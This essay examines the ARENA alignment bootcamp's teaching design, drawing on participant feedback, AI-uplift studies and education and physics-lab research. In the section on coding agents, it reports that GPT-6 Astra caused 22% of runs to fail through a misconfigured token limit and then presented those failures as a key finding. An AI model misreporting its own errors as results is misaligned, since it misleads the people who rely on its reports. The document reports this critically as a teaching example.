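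James Hindmarch, ARENA's programme lead, partly agreed with the proposal. He expects that four weeks of sprints would be more effective for people who already know the material, but he doubts that enough such people would apply, because most people struggle to get through it alone. A participant in ARENA 8.0 similarly wrote that they would not have learned even 10% of it by themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the average estimate of 9.6 weeks of self-study. Perhaps 9.6 weeks is how long the work would take someone who kept at it.

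The proposer also thinks that most ARENA participants could already do solid research sprints without the course. This is plausible for the eight people in ARENA 8.0 who arrived with AI safety experience, but less so for the rest. The whole group's average rating for PyTorch, the software library used in the exercises, was 4.3 out of 10 at the start.

The original proposal was to drop the teaching assistants to make the programme easier to expand. Hindmarch replied that teaching assistants are not the main limit on ARENA's size, and that a less structured course would probably need more of them if it was to work for people early in their training. The proposer then withdrew the claim about expansion but kept the idea that current MATS fellows could mentor each sprint for a week.

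Another commenter predicted that participants in such a week would be rusty, lose hours to problems with their tools and sometimes not know what to try next. To prevent this, the organisers would have to prepare specific projects of 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals. By the proposer's count, an ARENA day contains about six hours of work, so a five-day sprint has about 30. If revision and setup take two days, 18 hours remain for the research. If the organisers supply the question and the goals to save time, participants make fewer of the decisions that the sprint was supposed to leave to them.

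The evaluations week supports the same conclusion, because participants had less feedback and asked for more. A sprint would have no automated tests, so a mentor would have to notice that 60 against 50 proves little.

**Competition from other programmes.** Several people in the discussion liked the sprints but wanted them in addition to ARENA. Hindmarch pointed out that there are already many research programmes and relatively few that teach the skills people need for them, so turning ARENA into another research programme might add little. The proposer replied that sprints would still serve ARENA's participants better. Both can be right, because a change that helps participants could still leave the field with too few programmes that teach these skills.

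### What ARBOx adds

The proposer's main evidence comes from ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA in Oxford. Its second iteration spent five days on image networks, transformers and interpretability, then two on reinforcement learning and three on projects. At least four ARBOx participants went on to selective research fellowships: two at LASR Labs, one at MATS and one in Anthropic's programme.

The proposer thinks this suggests that courses like ARENA work largely as a signal. Getting in shows other programmes that someone is talented, whether or not the course teaches them much. In the proposer's view, these four people would have had a good chance of a fellowship anyway. The proposer also questions what another three weeks at ARENA add if ARBOx did help them.

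Hindmarch drew the opposite conclusion, that a structured course makes people better applicants. We can't tell from four successes which explanation is right, because nobody knows how similar people fared without ARBOx. ARENA's own job figures have the same weakness. Six of the 26 ARENA 8.0 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety by the end, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Hindmarch also mentioned an unpublished ARENA analysis of borderline applicants, in which attending made a difference to what people did afterwards. That is a better comparison, but he conceded that the signal could explain this effect too.

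Someone who has worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx replied with survey results. Participants agreed strongly that the course had helped them develop technical skills, averaging 9.15 out of 10, but agreed much less with statements about its value as a signal. Those with more research experience seemed to find it no less useful for their skills. Of the 19 people who answered the survey after the second iteration, 14 were happy with the length, five wanted a longer course and none wanted a shorter one.

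So participants do not experience ARBOx as just a way to get a credential. But a fellowship's selection committee may value the credential more than participants realise, and the person who presented these figures warned that end-of-course ratings can mislead. ARBOx was running a six-month follow-up survey, which should be more informative because by then people will have tried to use what they learned.

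One former ARENA participant, who posts as sturb and has since completed MATS, enjoyed the program and thinks most people in AI safety would benefit from it, but found that solving the exercises did not help much with doing better research. Sturb did benefit from the confidence to pursue research, the relationships, the contact with people at LISA and the validation of being admitted. Sturb thinks the most valuable technical content, mainly how transformers work and parts of the interpretability week, would fit into a single week.

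This is one person's memory, and people do not always notice where a skill came from. Someone who now reads a model's code easily may have forgotten that they once could not. Still, sturb is describing research done after the course, which is what matters, while ARENA's surveys end on the last day. The proposer suggested in response a short questionnaire for former participants, which would take little effort and would at least show whether sturb's experience is common.

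### Coding agents and the case for notebooks

Sturb also argues that AI coding agents have weakened the case for notebooks. Participants spend much of their notebook time on details of code that sturb thinks researchers can now leave to an agent fairly safely. The hard parts are knowing which questions to ask, designing good experiments and getting the most information out of them.

Agents speed up well-defined work. In the pilot study from *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight. The task had a fixed goal and a number to improve, much like a notebook exercise.

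Agents do worse when the goal is less clear. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises an earlier round of tests in which the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer.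 It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a larger task in which agents tried to discover a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. Their best attempts achieved at most 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

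These results support sturb's view of which skills are scarce, but they give less support to the idea that people can safely leave details such as the token limit to an agent. To catch the mistake, a reviewer has to know that a token limit can cut a model off before it answers, and has to look at the empty outputs before believing the conclusion. A notebook can teach how the limit works, but students get no practice in suspecting it if the instructor has already set it to a sensible value.

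The gap may not last. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Hong and colleagues expect models to meet the human standard on more tasks. Most of Epoch's work also differs from alignment engineering, since it includes designing graphics and drafting articles.

Agentic coding workflows were among the topics ARENA 8.0 participants most often wanted added, and the proposal would teach them in Week Zero. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment would make a good exercise for either course. An instructor could give participants the code, the outputs and the agent's confident summary, and ask whether they believe the summary. They would not know in advance that anything had gone wrong, unlike the students who receive ARENA's failed steering experiment.

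## Experiments on how much help learners need and when

ARENA's surveys have no comparison group, but education researchers have been running experiments for about forty years that give some learners more help than others. Few of these learners resemble ARENA's participants, and most were school pupils or undergraduates who spent an hour or two on algebra, electricity or beginners' programming and took a test soon afterwards.

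Researchers usually report such results as an effect size, written d or g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If d is 0.5, the average learner in the higher-scoring group outscores about 69% of the other group.

### Worked examples

In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper published five experiments on how students learn to rearrange algebraic equations. They had some students solve one equation after another, while others alternated between studying a worked example and solving a similar equation. The students who studied examples got through the material faster. Afterwards they also solved new equations faster and with fewer errors, but only if those equations had the same structure as the ones they had practised.

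Sweller attributes this "worked-example effect" to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few things at once. A beginner solving (a + b)/c = d for a compares the equation with the goal, looks for a step that brings them closer, and keeps track of what is left to do. They may get the right answer but have little capacity left to notice the general pattern, which is to clear the denominator first and then move b. A worked example shows them the pattern, so they don't have to search for each step.

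The experiments compared problems alone with a mixture of examples and problems, as *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (Renkl, Atkinson and Maier, 2000) points out, so they don't prove that studying examples beats solving problems, though they are sometimes cited as proof of this. The order of examples and problems also matters. In a 1993 experiment by Trafton and Reiser, which Renkl and colleagues describe, everyone got the same kind of examples and problems. People who solved a problem directly after each example did better on a later test, and finished it faster, than people who saw all six examples first. That supports the layout of most notebooks, in which an exercise follows each explanation.

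A strong programmer who doesn't need a worked example of a loop may well need one for path patching. They have to keep track of two prompts, two sets of activations and one chosen route through the model while still learning what the method is for.

### Completion problems

The closest thing to a fill-in notebook in this literature is the completion problem, a partly written program that the student must extend or finish. Van Merriënboer (1990), in *Strategies for Programming Instruction in High School*, tested it on 57 pupils who had volunteered for a ten-lesson programming course. One group modified and extended existing programs, and a matched group designed and wrote new ones. At the end of the course, the completion group was better at constructing programs, and fewer of its members had dropped out.

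However, the completion group was no better at interpreting programs. Van Merriënboer suspected that these pupils had learned to use templates, or standard chunks of code, without necessarily understanding how they worked. A student who passes the digit-score exercise by matching matrix dimensions has the same problem.

Van Merriënboer and de Croock (1992), in *Strategies for computer-based programming instruction*, repeated the comparison with 40 undergraduates who were new to programming and spent two and a half hours learning to draw shapes with code. Students who had to write new programs often stopped to look for a useful example. Those who completed partly written programs mostly had what they needed in front of them, and they again used the templates better, both when writing programs and in a multiple-choice test. Van Merriënboer and de Croock think incomplete programs help because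 nobody can finish one without studying it carefully. Whether a program requires careful study depends on where the gap is, as the digit-score exercise shows.

Students in both experiments were learning the basics of programming, which ARENA's applicants already know. The results probably apply best to someone learning the conventions of an unfamiliar library, such as how to save an activation in TransformerLens. Neither experiment measured whether students could decide what program to write.

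### Fading

If examples suit beginners and problems suit more advanced students, an instructor has to move students from one to the other. Renkl and colleagues tested "fading", or removing one step of the solution at a time.

The first experiment involved two ninth-grade physics classes in Germany. Pupils calculated the cost of running electrical devices, such as a furnace that draws 20 amps at 1,000 volts all month. This takes three steps. The power is 20 kilowatts, the energy over 30 days is 14,400 kilowatt-hours, and at 0.22 marks per kilowatt-hour the bill is 3,168 marks. One class, with 20 pupils, saw a complete example, then one without the last step, then one without the last two, and finally a problem with no steps supplied. The other class, with 15 pupils, saw a complete example followed by a problem with no steps supplied, twice. Pupils in both classes therefore had to work out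 six of the twelve steps themselves.

| Test two days later | Fading | Example, then problem |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure, new story and numbers | 79% | 62% |
| Different structure | 36% | 21% |

The first gap corresponds to an effect size (d) of about 0.65. A problem with a different structure might give the yearly bill for a fridge and ask for its power, so pupils had to work backwards. The gap on these problems was not statistically significant, but with only 35 pupils, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. One of the researchers taught both classes, and the pupils were not randomly assigned.

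Renkl and colleagues then randomly assigned 54 psychology students to the same two arrangements, this time using probability problems and removing the first solution step first. Fading again helped students on problems like the ones they had practised, apparently because they made fewer errors while learning.

The weaker result on unfamiliar problems has persisted. To address this, *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill, 2003) added prompts asking learners to name the principle behind each worked step. The combination produced medium to large effects on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. A notebook could include a prompt such as "Why do we read the scores at the last position?", which takes an instructor a minute to write.

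Fading also works better when it adapts to each student's understanding. Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010), in *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, used tutoring software that removed worked steps either on a fixed schedule or once a student seemed to understand them. Students learned most with the adaptive version and least with ordinary problem solving, in both a laboratory and a classroom.

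ARENA's participants get more freedom over the weeks, but the experiments removed help within a single type of problem. For alignment engineering, that might look like four short notebooks on truth probes, each about a different topic:

| Notebook | Extract the activations | Train the probe | Try to break the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| 2 | Supplied | Supplied | Student |
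| 3 | Supplied | Student | Student |
| 4 | Student | Student | Student |

Removing the last step first lets students start practising doubt in the second notebook instead of waiting until they can write all the code. Nobody has tested this sequence. After seeing negated sentences in the first notebook, students might just negate the sentences in the next three, which would be the narrow transfer that Renkl and colleagues found.

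### When help gets in the way

Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and others found that help can start to do harm as learners improve, which they call the expertise reversal effect. Renkl and Atkinson, in *Structuring the Transition From Example Study to Problem Solving*, similarly conclude that examples work very well early on and that solving problems works better later. The usual explanation is again that working memory is limited. Someone who already knows how to do a task still has to read the help and match it to their own way of thinking, which uses working memory without teaching them anything.

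Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod have since pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support (d = 0.505), while those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less.

Strong programmers may still need the notebooks. In the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, Kalyuga explains that "expertise" here means skill at one narrow task, not general professional ability. A software engineer with ten years' experience can be a novice at reinforcement learning. A physicist with a PhD may know the linear algebra behind a probe and still struggle with PyTorch.

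Even a small difference in knowledge can change whether extra help is useful. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), 93 students learned about statistical data analysis. The researchers created "experts" by giving some students an introductory text with extra examples and illustrations. Whether additional explanations helped or hurt on the transfer test depended on which text a student had read, but this pattern did not appear on the test of what students remembered.

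For a bootcamp, this means the same notebook can be too hard for one participant and tedious for their partner. ARENA 7.0 participants arrived much more confident about building a DQN agent than ARENA 8.0 participants, so the two groups probably needed different amounts of help with the same exercise. Hidden hints and permission to skip exercises let participants adjust the help themselves, but a beginner who overestimates their understanding might turn it off too early. The adaptive software in Salden's experiments didn't rely on students to judge how much help they needed. A short task at the start of the day would be a better guide to this than participants' ratings of themselves.

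### Trying the problem before the lesson

Research on "productive failure" seems to contradict this. In a well-known task by Manu Kapur, students see how many goals several footballers scored each year and invent ways to measure who is the most consistent. They almost never come up with the standard deviation. A teacher then compares their attempts with it and explains why it works.

Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies in which some students tried a problem before the lesson and others had the lesson first. Students who tried the problem first did moderately better (g = 0.36, 95% interval 0.20 to 0.51). The advantage was larger in studies that followed Kapur's design closely, for instance by choosing problems with several plausible approaches and building the lesson on the students' attempts.

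Sinha describes the limits of productive failure in Tech & Learning's *Study: Productive Failure a Success in Education*. The advantage of trying first did not hold for second and fifth graders or extend to learning procedures. Students who only need to calculate a standard deviation learn that equally well from a lesson followed by practice, but trying first seems to help students understand why the steps work and use the idea in a new setting.

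*Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021) describes an ETH Zurich course in which students could try extra problems before five key lectures each semester. About 60% did. Historically, 55% of students passed the course, and the pass rate among those who did the problems was 20 percent higher. This is weak evidence that the problems helped, because students who volunteer for extra work would likely have passed anyway.

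The findings on productive failure and worked examples conflict less than they seem to. In the classic worked-example studies, students were learning to apply a method, and the gowas to do so quickly and accurately. In Kapur's design, students try to invent the method, always receive the explanation afterwards, and show most of their gain on questions about meaning. Renkl and colleagues also describe an experiment on interest calculations in which people learned more when they tried a problem and then studied a worked example of the same type than when they only studied examples. Those who tried a problem first worked through the example more actively.

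ARENA's exercise on indirect object identification could be changed in this way. Before mentioning logit difference, the instructor would show students the model's scores for a few prompts and give them 20 minutes to invent a measure of how well it picks the right name. Some would count how often the right name is the top choice, and others would use its probability. The instructor would then show them a prompt where the model's top choice is "the" and ask them to score it with each measure. Students would still write the same three-line function, but they would understand what problem it solves.

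This meta-analysis is probably the strongest evidence for giving able adults some open-ended work early, because the benefit shows up in older students and in transfer. It supports 20 minutes of struggle followed by an explanation, but doesn't cover a week-long sprint in which nobody explains anything at the end.

### The dispute over minimal guidance

In 2006, Paul Kirschner, Sweller and Richard Clark published a critique of discovery learning, inquiry learning and problem-based learning, in which students learn by working on realistic problems. They argued that novices use their limited working memory to search for solutions and learn little from it, and that the evidence favours strong guidance until learners know enough to guide themselves. They also objected to the idea that students should learn science by doing what scientists do, because scientists already have the knowledge that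 makes an investigation productive.

Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Duncan and Clark Chinn replied in 2007 that this lumped very different kinds of teaching together. Good inquiry and problem-based courses give students a lot of guidance, such as structured tasks, prompts, tutor feedback and short explanations when needed. In their view, such courses also teach reasoning and self-directed learning, which a test of factual knowledge may not measure.

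The exchange resumed in 2022, when Lin Zhang, Kirschner, William Cobern and Sweller argued that science education policy favoured inquiry even though controlled experiments did not adequately support it. Ton de Jong and twelve colleagues, including Hmelo-Silver and Chinn, replied in 2023 that the evidence as a whole shows that inquiry works well for conceptual understanding when students get suitable support, and that teachers should combine it with direct instruction. Sweller and colleagues answered in 2024 that much of the favourable evidence comes from programmes that change many things at once. If a new course introduces inquiry, better materials and extra teacher training together, nobody can tell which of them raised the scores.

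Both sides now accept that beginners need substantial help and that learners should eventually work without it. They still disagree about whether novices should get an explanation before they investigate anything, and about which studies count as evidence. Sweller's objection that experiments should change only one thing at a time is fair, and it applies equally to ARENA, where learners get the notebooks, teaching assistants and shared office together. But experiments that isolate one change tend to be short and to test something easy to mark, so they provide little evidence about a skill that takes months to develop.

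The dispute has limited bearing on the proposal to replace ARENA's notebooks with sprints, because a sprint could be guided or unguided. A sprint with a prepared question and a mentor who reads the results every day would be guided inquiry in Hmelo-Silver's sense, but without the mentor it would be close to what Kirschner and colleagues criticised. Physics departments have compared guided and open-ended laboratory courses over whole terms, and those comparisons are more relevant to the proposal than experiments with an hour of algebra.

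### Automated grading and trial and error

A student can use an instant test to learn what they did wrong, or to get their code to pass without thinking about the mistake. For example, a student whose logit-difference function fails ARENA's test might swap the two names, run it again and see it pass. They may have understood the sign error, or they may just have tried the only other order.

*A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (2020) reports that once students in Berkeley's introductory courses could run the tests on their own computers at any time, many reran them after every small change. Professional programmers do this too, but they often have to write the tests first, and in research it may be impossible to write a test until someone has decided what a correct result would look like.

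In *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity*, Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021) tried to make students in a third-year software engineering course check their own work. Students worked in pairs on a program of about 1,000 lines, which the autograder ran against 42 tests. In the new version of the course, a pair whose grade fell from one submission to the next permanently lost half the difference. For example, a drop from 89 to 87 lowered the pair's maximum possible grade to 99. The course did not penalize each pair's largest drop.

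| | Autumn 2019, no penalty (163 pairs) | Winter 2020, penalty (137 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of submissions | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Pairs whose grade fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Average grade | 92% | 82% |

Baniassad and colleagues emphasise that submissions halved while the median grade hardly changed. But the average grade fell by ten points, so a minority of pairs must have done very badly. One pair waited so long to submit that they missed the deadline. Twelve others said they stopped at 90–95% because trying for more seemed too risky, but that alone can't explain a ten-point drop.

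The halving may also be exaggerated. In the first semester, students shared unfinished code through the same system, and the researchers had to count every upload as a submission. When they introduced the penalty, they also removed a 12-hour wait between grade requests and stopped grading how thoroughly students tested their own code. Even so, 83 students said, unprompted, that they had done more testing of their own, and about 50 mentioned stress.

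These students could already program, so the result applies better to ARENA's participants than most results do. A bootcamp has no grades to deduct from, and a rule that makes people afraid to try things would prepare them badly for research. Asking students to write one test of their own before they run the instructor's would encourage the same habit without the penalty.

Other courses have limited how often students get feedback. Leinonen, Denny and Whalley (2022), in *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects*, describe an "energy bar" that drained with each submission and refilled over time. Its designers wanted students to start earlier, but students just submitted less often.

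Leinonen and colleagues compared two ways of giving feedback in their own first-year course. In 2019, 952 students could get results at two optional deadlines before the final one. In 2020, 918 students got results immediately during the last five days, with two free submissions per task and a further 10% penalty for each one after that, up to 70%. The two arrangements produced different patterns of submission, especially among weaker students. The project was a different game each year, so the comparison is more reliable evidence of how students behaved than of how much they learned.

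Hiding the tests may not solve the problem either, because students can still use the score to guide their work. One of Baniassad's students, who described the test suite as hidden, admitted that without the penalty they would have been tempted to use it as their main measure of progress. Controlled comparisons are scarce, and *A Survey on Feedback Types in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (2025) finds only a few systematic studies of different kinds of automated feedback, even for beginners. For a notebook, a sensible compromise is to show tests that catch simple mistakes, such as an output of the wrong shape, and hold back one unusual case whose result students predict before they run it.

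Written comments from a person may add something that test results lack. *Effects of Human vs. Automatic Feedback on Students' Understanding of AI Concepts* (2020) compares students who received human feedback in an AI course with students who received automatic feedback. The human feedback group got better grades overall, most clearly in the middle half of each group. The paper suggests this is because people commented on how the code related to the underlying logic, which a list of failed tests does not do. A similar comment on an AI evaluation might be that the code runs correctly but the question has two defensible answers.

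### Learning a new library with an AI assistant

Of these studies, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) has the participants most like ARENA's. The 52 participants were mostly freelance or professional software developers, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years. All used Python every week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as printing a timer every second while other functions run.

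Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks that looked much like notebook exercises, with instructions, short explanations of the concepts and starter code. Everyone could search the web. Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the participants a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write a complete, correct answer to both tasks. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

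The group with the assistant scored 17% lower (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15%. Each group had only 26 people, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for d of roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The time saved with the assistant was not statistically significant, although everyone in that group finished the second task and four people in the other group did not.

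The largest gap was on the debugging questions. The median participant ran into three errors during the tasks without AI and one with it. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught people how Trio works. In the work by Renkl and colleagues, by contrast, fading seemed to help because learners made fewer errors. The kind of error may explain the difference. In Trio, forgetting to wait for a function produces a warning that points to the concept the quiz tests. A psychology student who gets a probability wrong sees the right answer on the next page and may learn nothing from the mistake.

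An earlier pilot supports this distinction. Only 60% of the people without AI finished in time, and several got stuck on Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study. Notebook authors can likewise supply the plotting code and leave students to struggle with the part they came to learn.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted most of them into six patterns:

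| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
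| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

This breakdown is much weaker evidence than the main result, though people often cite it as advice on how to use AI. The 86% figure comes from two people. Participants also chose their own approach, and someone who already half understands a topic is more likely to ask a good conceptual question about it.

People who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, so typing by itself doesn't seem to help. The benefit of following ARENA's old advice to write out code by hand, such as attention's matrix multiplications, would have to come from working out what to write.

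The study covers one library, one hour and a quiz immediately afterwards. It also used a chat window, whereas many programmers now hand whole tasks to coding agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people don't even have to write a question. The newer *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) shows what this can look like later. Novices first built a web application, some with unrestricted AI help. The researchers then removed a keyword that made the program wait for data, along with the code that undid failed changes. The application still seemed to work under ideal conditions. Novices who had used unrestricted AI searched the buttons and other visible parts for the fault and largely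 ignored the code that fetched the data. A probe that reads the wrong token is a similar bug.

Banning AI during exercises may not work. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved this by switching platforms and checking screen recordings, which few bootcamps would want to do.

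*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) proposes a more useful experiment, which would vary whether the AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation, and then test people without the AI. ARENA could run a simple version in which half the participants get an assistant that writes code and the other half get one that only gives hints. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.5, ARENA would need about 128 people, which would take five rounds the size of ARENA 8.0.

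## Physics laboratories: guided and open-ended courses compared

Physics students have long spent a few hours a week in a teaching laboratory. In a traditional lab, the instructions give every step and the instructor knows what the result should be. Holmes, Olsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Value added or misattributed?* that early courses instead let students discover phenomena through experiments. Growing enrolments and stricter curricula turned these courses into fixed procedures that critics call "cookbook" labs.

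Some departments have since returned to more open work and measured the effects. Their courses run for a term or longer and often enrol hundreds of students, so these studies can detect effects that a study of a 26-person bootcamp would miss. They measured three outcomes: experimental reasoning (how students improve a measurement and decide what it shows), knowledge of the physics in the course, and attitudes towards experiments. The results differ across the three outcomes, of which experimental reasoning is the closest to research judgement.

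### A pendulum lab

A common first experiment asks whether a pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing out and back, depends on how far it swings. The textbook formula suggests that it doesn't:

T = 2π√(L/g)

Here L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula is an approximation for small swings. If a pendulum has a period of about 2 seconds, releasing it from 20° instead of 10° lengthens the period by about 0.0115 seconds, which a careful student can detect with a stopwatch.

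In *Lessons from pendulums*, Descamps, Tobin and colleagues (2025) describe how three universities teach this experiment. At Cornell, students work in a Jupyter or Colab notebook that contains the instructions and some starter code for processing data. They build a pendulum and measure its period at 10° and 20°, but the instructions don't specify how. They then investigate how to reduce the uncertainty, for instance by timing several swings together.

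Before the second session, students try to invent a way of telling whether two sets of measurements really differ, and then learn a standard one:

t′ = (A − B) / √(δA² + δB²)

A and B are the two measurements, and δA and δB are their uncertainties. If t′ is below 1, the periods may be the same, or the measurements may be too poor to show a difference. Between 1 and 3, the result is unclear. Above 3, the periods probably differ, so students should look for an error in their method or question the formula.

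Suppose each stopwatch reading is off by about 0.1 seconds, and a group takes ten readings at each angle:

| Swings per reading | Uncertainty in each period | t′ | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 s | 0.3 | Measure more precisely |
| 10 | 0.0032 s | 2.6 | Measure more precisely |
| 20 | 0.0016 s | 5.2 | Check the method, then question the formula |

A group that stopped after the first row would wrongly conclude that it had confirmed the formula. Timing more swings doesn't fully solve the problem, because friction gradually makes the swings smaller, and the group has to decide when this starts to matter.

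In the second session, groups choose between reducing the uncertainty further and testing the formula's assumptions. They try several methods, exchange results with a group that made the other choice, and revise their experiment. Teaching assistants grade the quality of the process and explanation, not whether students reach the correct conclusion.

The instructor still supplies the question, the two angles, the statistic, and the cycle of measuring, comparing and revising. Students decide how to measure, what to change next and what to conclude. Later labs give them fewer instructions, a form of the fading that Renkl and colleagues tested.

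The universities disagree about how much written instruction to give students. The University of Washington Bothell also gives detailed instructions, but doesn't show students the formula until they have handed in their work. Tufts gives students half a page per session for the first two sessions, starting with the question of how precisely they can measure a pendulum's period. The Cornell and Bothell designers worry that students with too little guidance will feel lost and learn less. David Hammer, who teaches the Tufts version, worries that detailed instructions encourage students to follow steps without thinking, and hopes they will learn to cope with not knowing what to do.

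The shorter instructions require more from the staff. Tufts has at most 14 students in a lab section, compared with 20 at Cornell, and Hammer meets the teaching assistants for several hours every Friday to discuss what students did. Cornell has less time to prepare its assistants, so it relies more on written instructions. Descamps and colleagues explain the designs but don't test which one teaches students more.

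### Experimental reasoning

Holmes, Wieman and Bonn (2015), in *Teaching critical thinking*, tested the cycle in a year-long introductory course at a Canadian university. About 130 students practised comparing one measurement with another or with a model, deciding what to do next and improving their data. At first, the course gave them instructions to follow the cycle and marks for doing so, then gradually withdrew both. The control group, of similar size, had done the same experiments the year before without the cycle.

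In week 2, both groups did the pendulum experiment. Nearly everyone in the new course proposed or made improvements, as instructed, but few students in either group noticed that the formula was failing. Many in the new course wanted better data so that it would agree with the formula more closely.

By weeks 16 and 17, both groups had identical instructions. Students in the new course were still 12 times as likely as the control group to propose or make improvements to their methods, and more than half did so. A simple model of the electrical circuit used in week 17 predicts that the data will fall on a straight line through the origin, but hidden extra resistance in the circuit shifts the line. Over three quarters of the new group noticed the disagreement, nearly four times the share in the control group, and over half explained it correctly.

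About a third of the students took another lab course the following year, with different instructors and more complex experiments. Holmes and colleagues analysed reports from 48 students who had learned the cycle and 39 who had not. In an experiment where a model again needed correcting, 40% of the first group gave the physical reason, compared with 10% of the second. This is rare evidence of transfer over several months, although the experiment's instructions hinted at the problem. The first group's reports also showed more sophisticated reasoning on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

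The comparison has some weaknesses. Students were not randomly assigned, and the main scorer knew which group the work came from, although a second scorer who did not know largely agreed on a sample. In week 17, the control group spent about an hour on another activity, which left two hours for the circuit instead of three. Holmes and colleagues checked what the new group had done after two hours and concluded that the extra time explained only part of the gap.

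In a better-controlled comparison at Cornell, Smith and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 43 students to labs that taught experimentation and 54 to labs that reinforced the lectures, according to Physics World's *Inquiry-led physics lab courses boost student engagement, finds study* (2020). The experimentation group was more likely to repeat and improve experiments, even without prompting, and to spot disagreements between data and a model. These students also stayed for an average of 118 minutes, slightly longer than the scheduled session, while the others stayed for an average of 91 minutes. The difference may partly reflect the design, because an open investigation, unlike a worksheet, has no set end.

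Walsh, Lewandowski and Holmes (2022) analysed surveys from over 20,000 students at more than 100 institutions. Students in labs that focused on experimental skills did better on a critical-thinking test than those in labs that reinforced lectures. Activities involving decisions and communication accounted for more than half of the difference. Instructors chose their own type of lab, so other differences between the courses may have contributed, but the result is consistent with the Canadian experiment.

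Working on something closer to real research may matter less. Markert, Verostek and colleagues (2026), in *CURE-like, not cure-all*, compared two open-ended labs at Cornell, which together enrolled 1,114 students over two semesters. One used pendulums, springs and circuits. The other used detectors for muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, and in the second semester particle physicists came to explain how the work related to their research. In both labs, students made decisions and finished with projects of their own. Markert and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the labs in critical thinking or in any of four measures of attitude.

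This comparison suggests that students can practise research judgement on a small or well-understood system. For a bootcamp, a small transformer that finds the largest digit may be good enough, and it costs much less to run than a frontier model. The comparison doesn't show that open-ended work makes no difference, since both labs were open-ended.

### Course knowledge

Many traditional labs aim to help students understand the physics taught in lectures. Holmes, Olsen and colleagues tested whether they do in nine courses at three American universities, where the labs were optional. Students who chose a lab typically did better in exams anyway, so instead of comparing overall scores, the researchers compared scores on exam questions about topics covered in the lab with scores on questions about other topics.

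Suppose students who took the lab average 80% on its topics and 75% on the others, while the rest of the class averages 70% and 65%. The lab students score higher on everything, but both groups do 5 points better on the lab topics, so the lab had no measurable benefit.

Holmes and colleagues found essentially no benefit from the labs, with an average of 0.24 percentage points and an uncertainty of 0.67. The benefit was no larger on conceptual questions, where one might expect hands-on experience to help most. The method would not detect a benefit if a lab improved students' understanding of every topic equally, but the researchers consider such a broad effect unlikely.

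Their explanation is that students spend these labs following procedures with unfamiliar equipment, after the instructor has already done the thinking about physics. *A scaffolded curriculum to foster experimental skills acquisition* (2024) likewise notes that in a traditional lab, instructors do most of the mental work that professional physicists would do themselves.

Open-ended labs don't seem to raise exam scores either. In *Measuring the Impact of Introductory Physics Labs on Learning*, Wieman and Holmes (2015) added modelling and experimental design to one traditional lab and still found no effect on the final exam. In Smith's experiment, the two groups did equally well in exams even though the experimentation labs covered only half as many physics topics. A department can therefore teach experimentation without measurably lowering exam scores, as long as students learn the content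 elsewhere.

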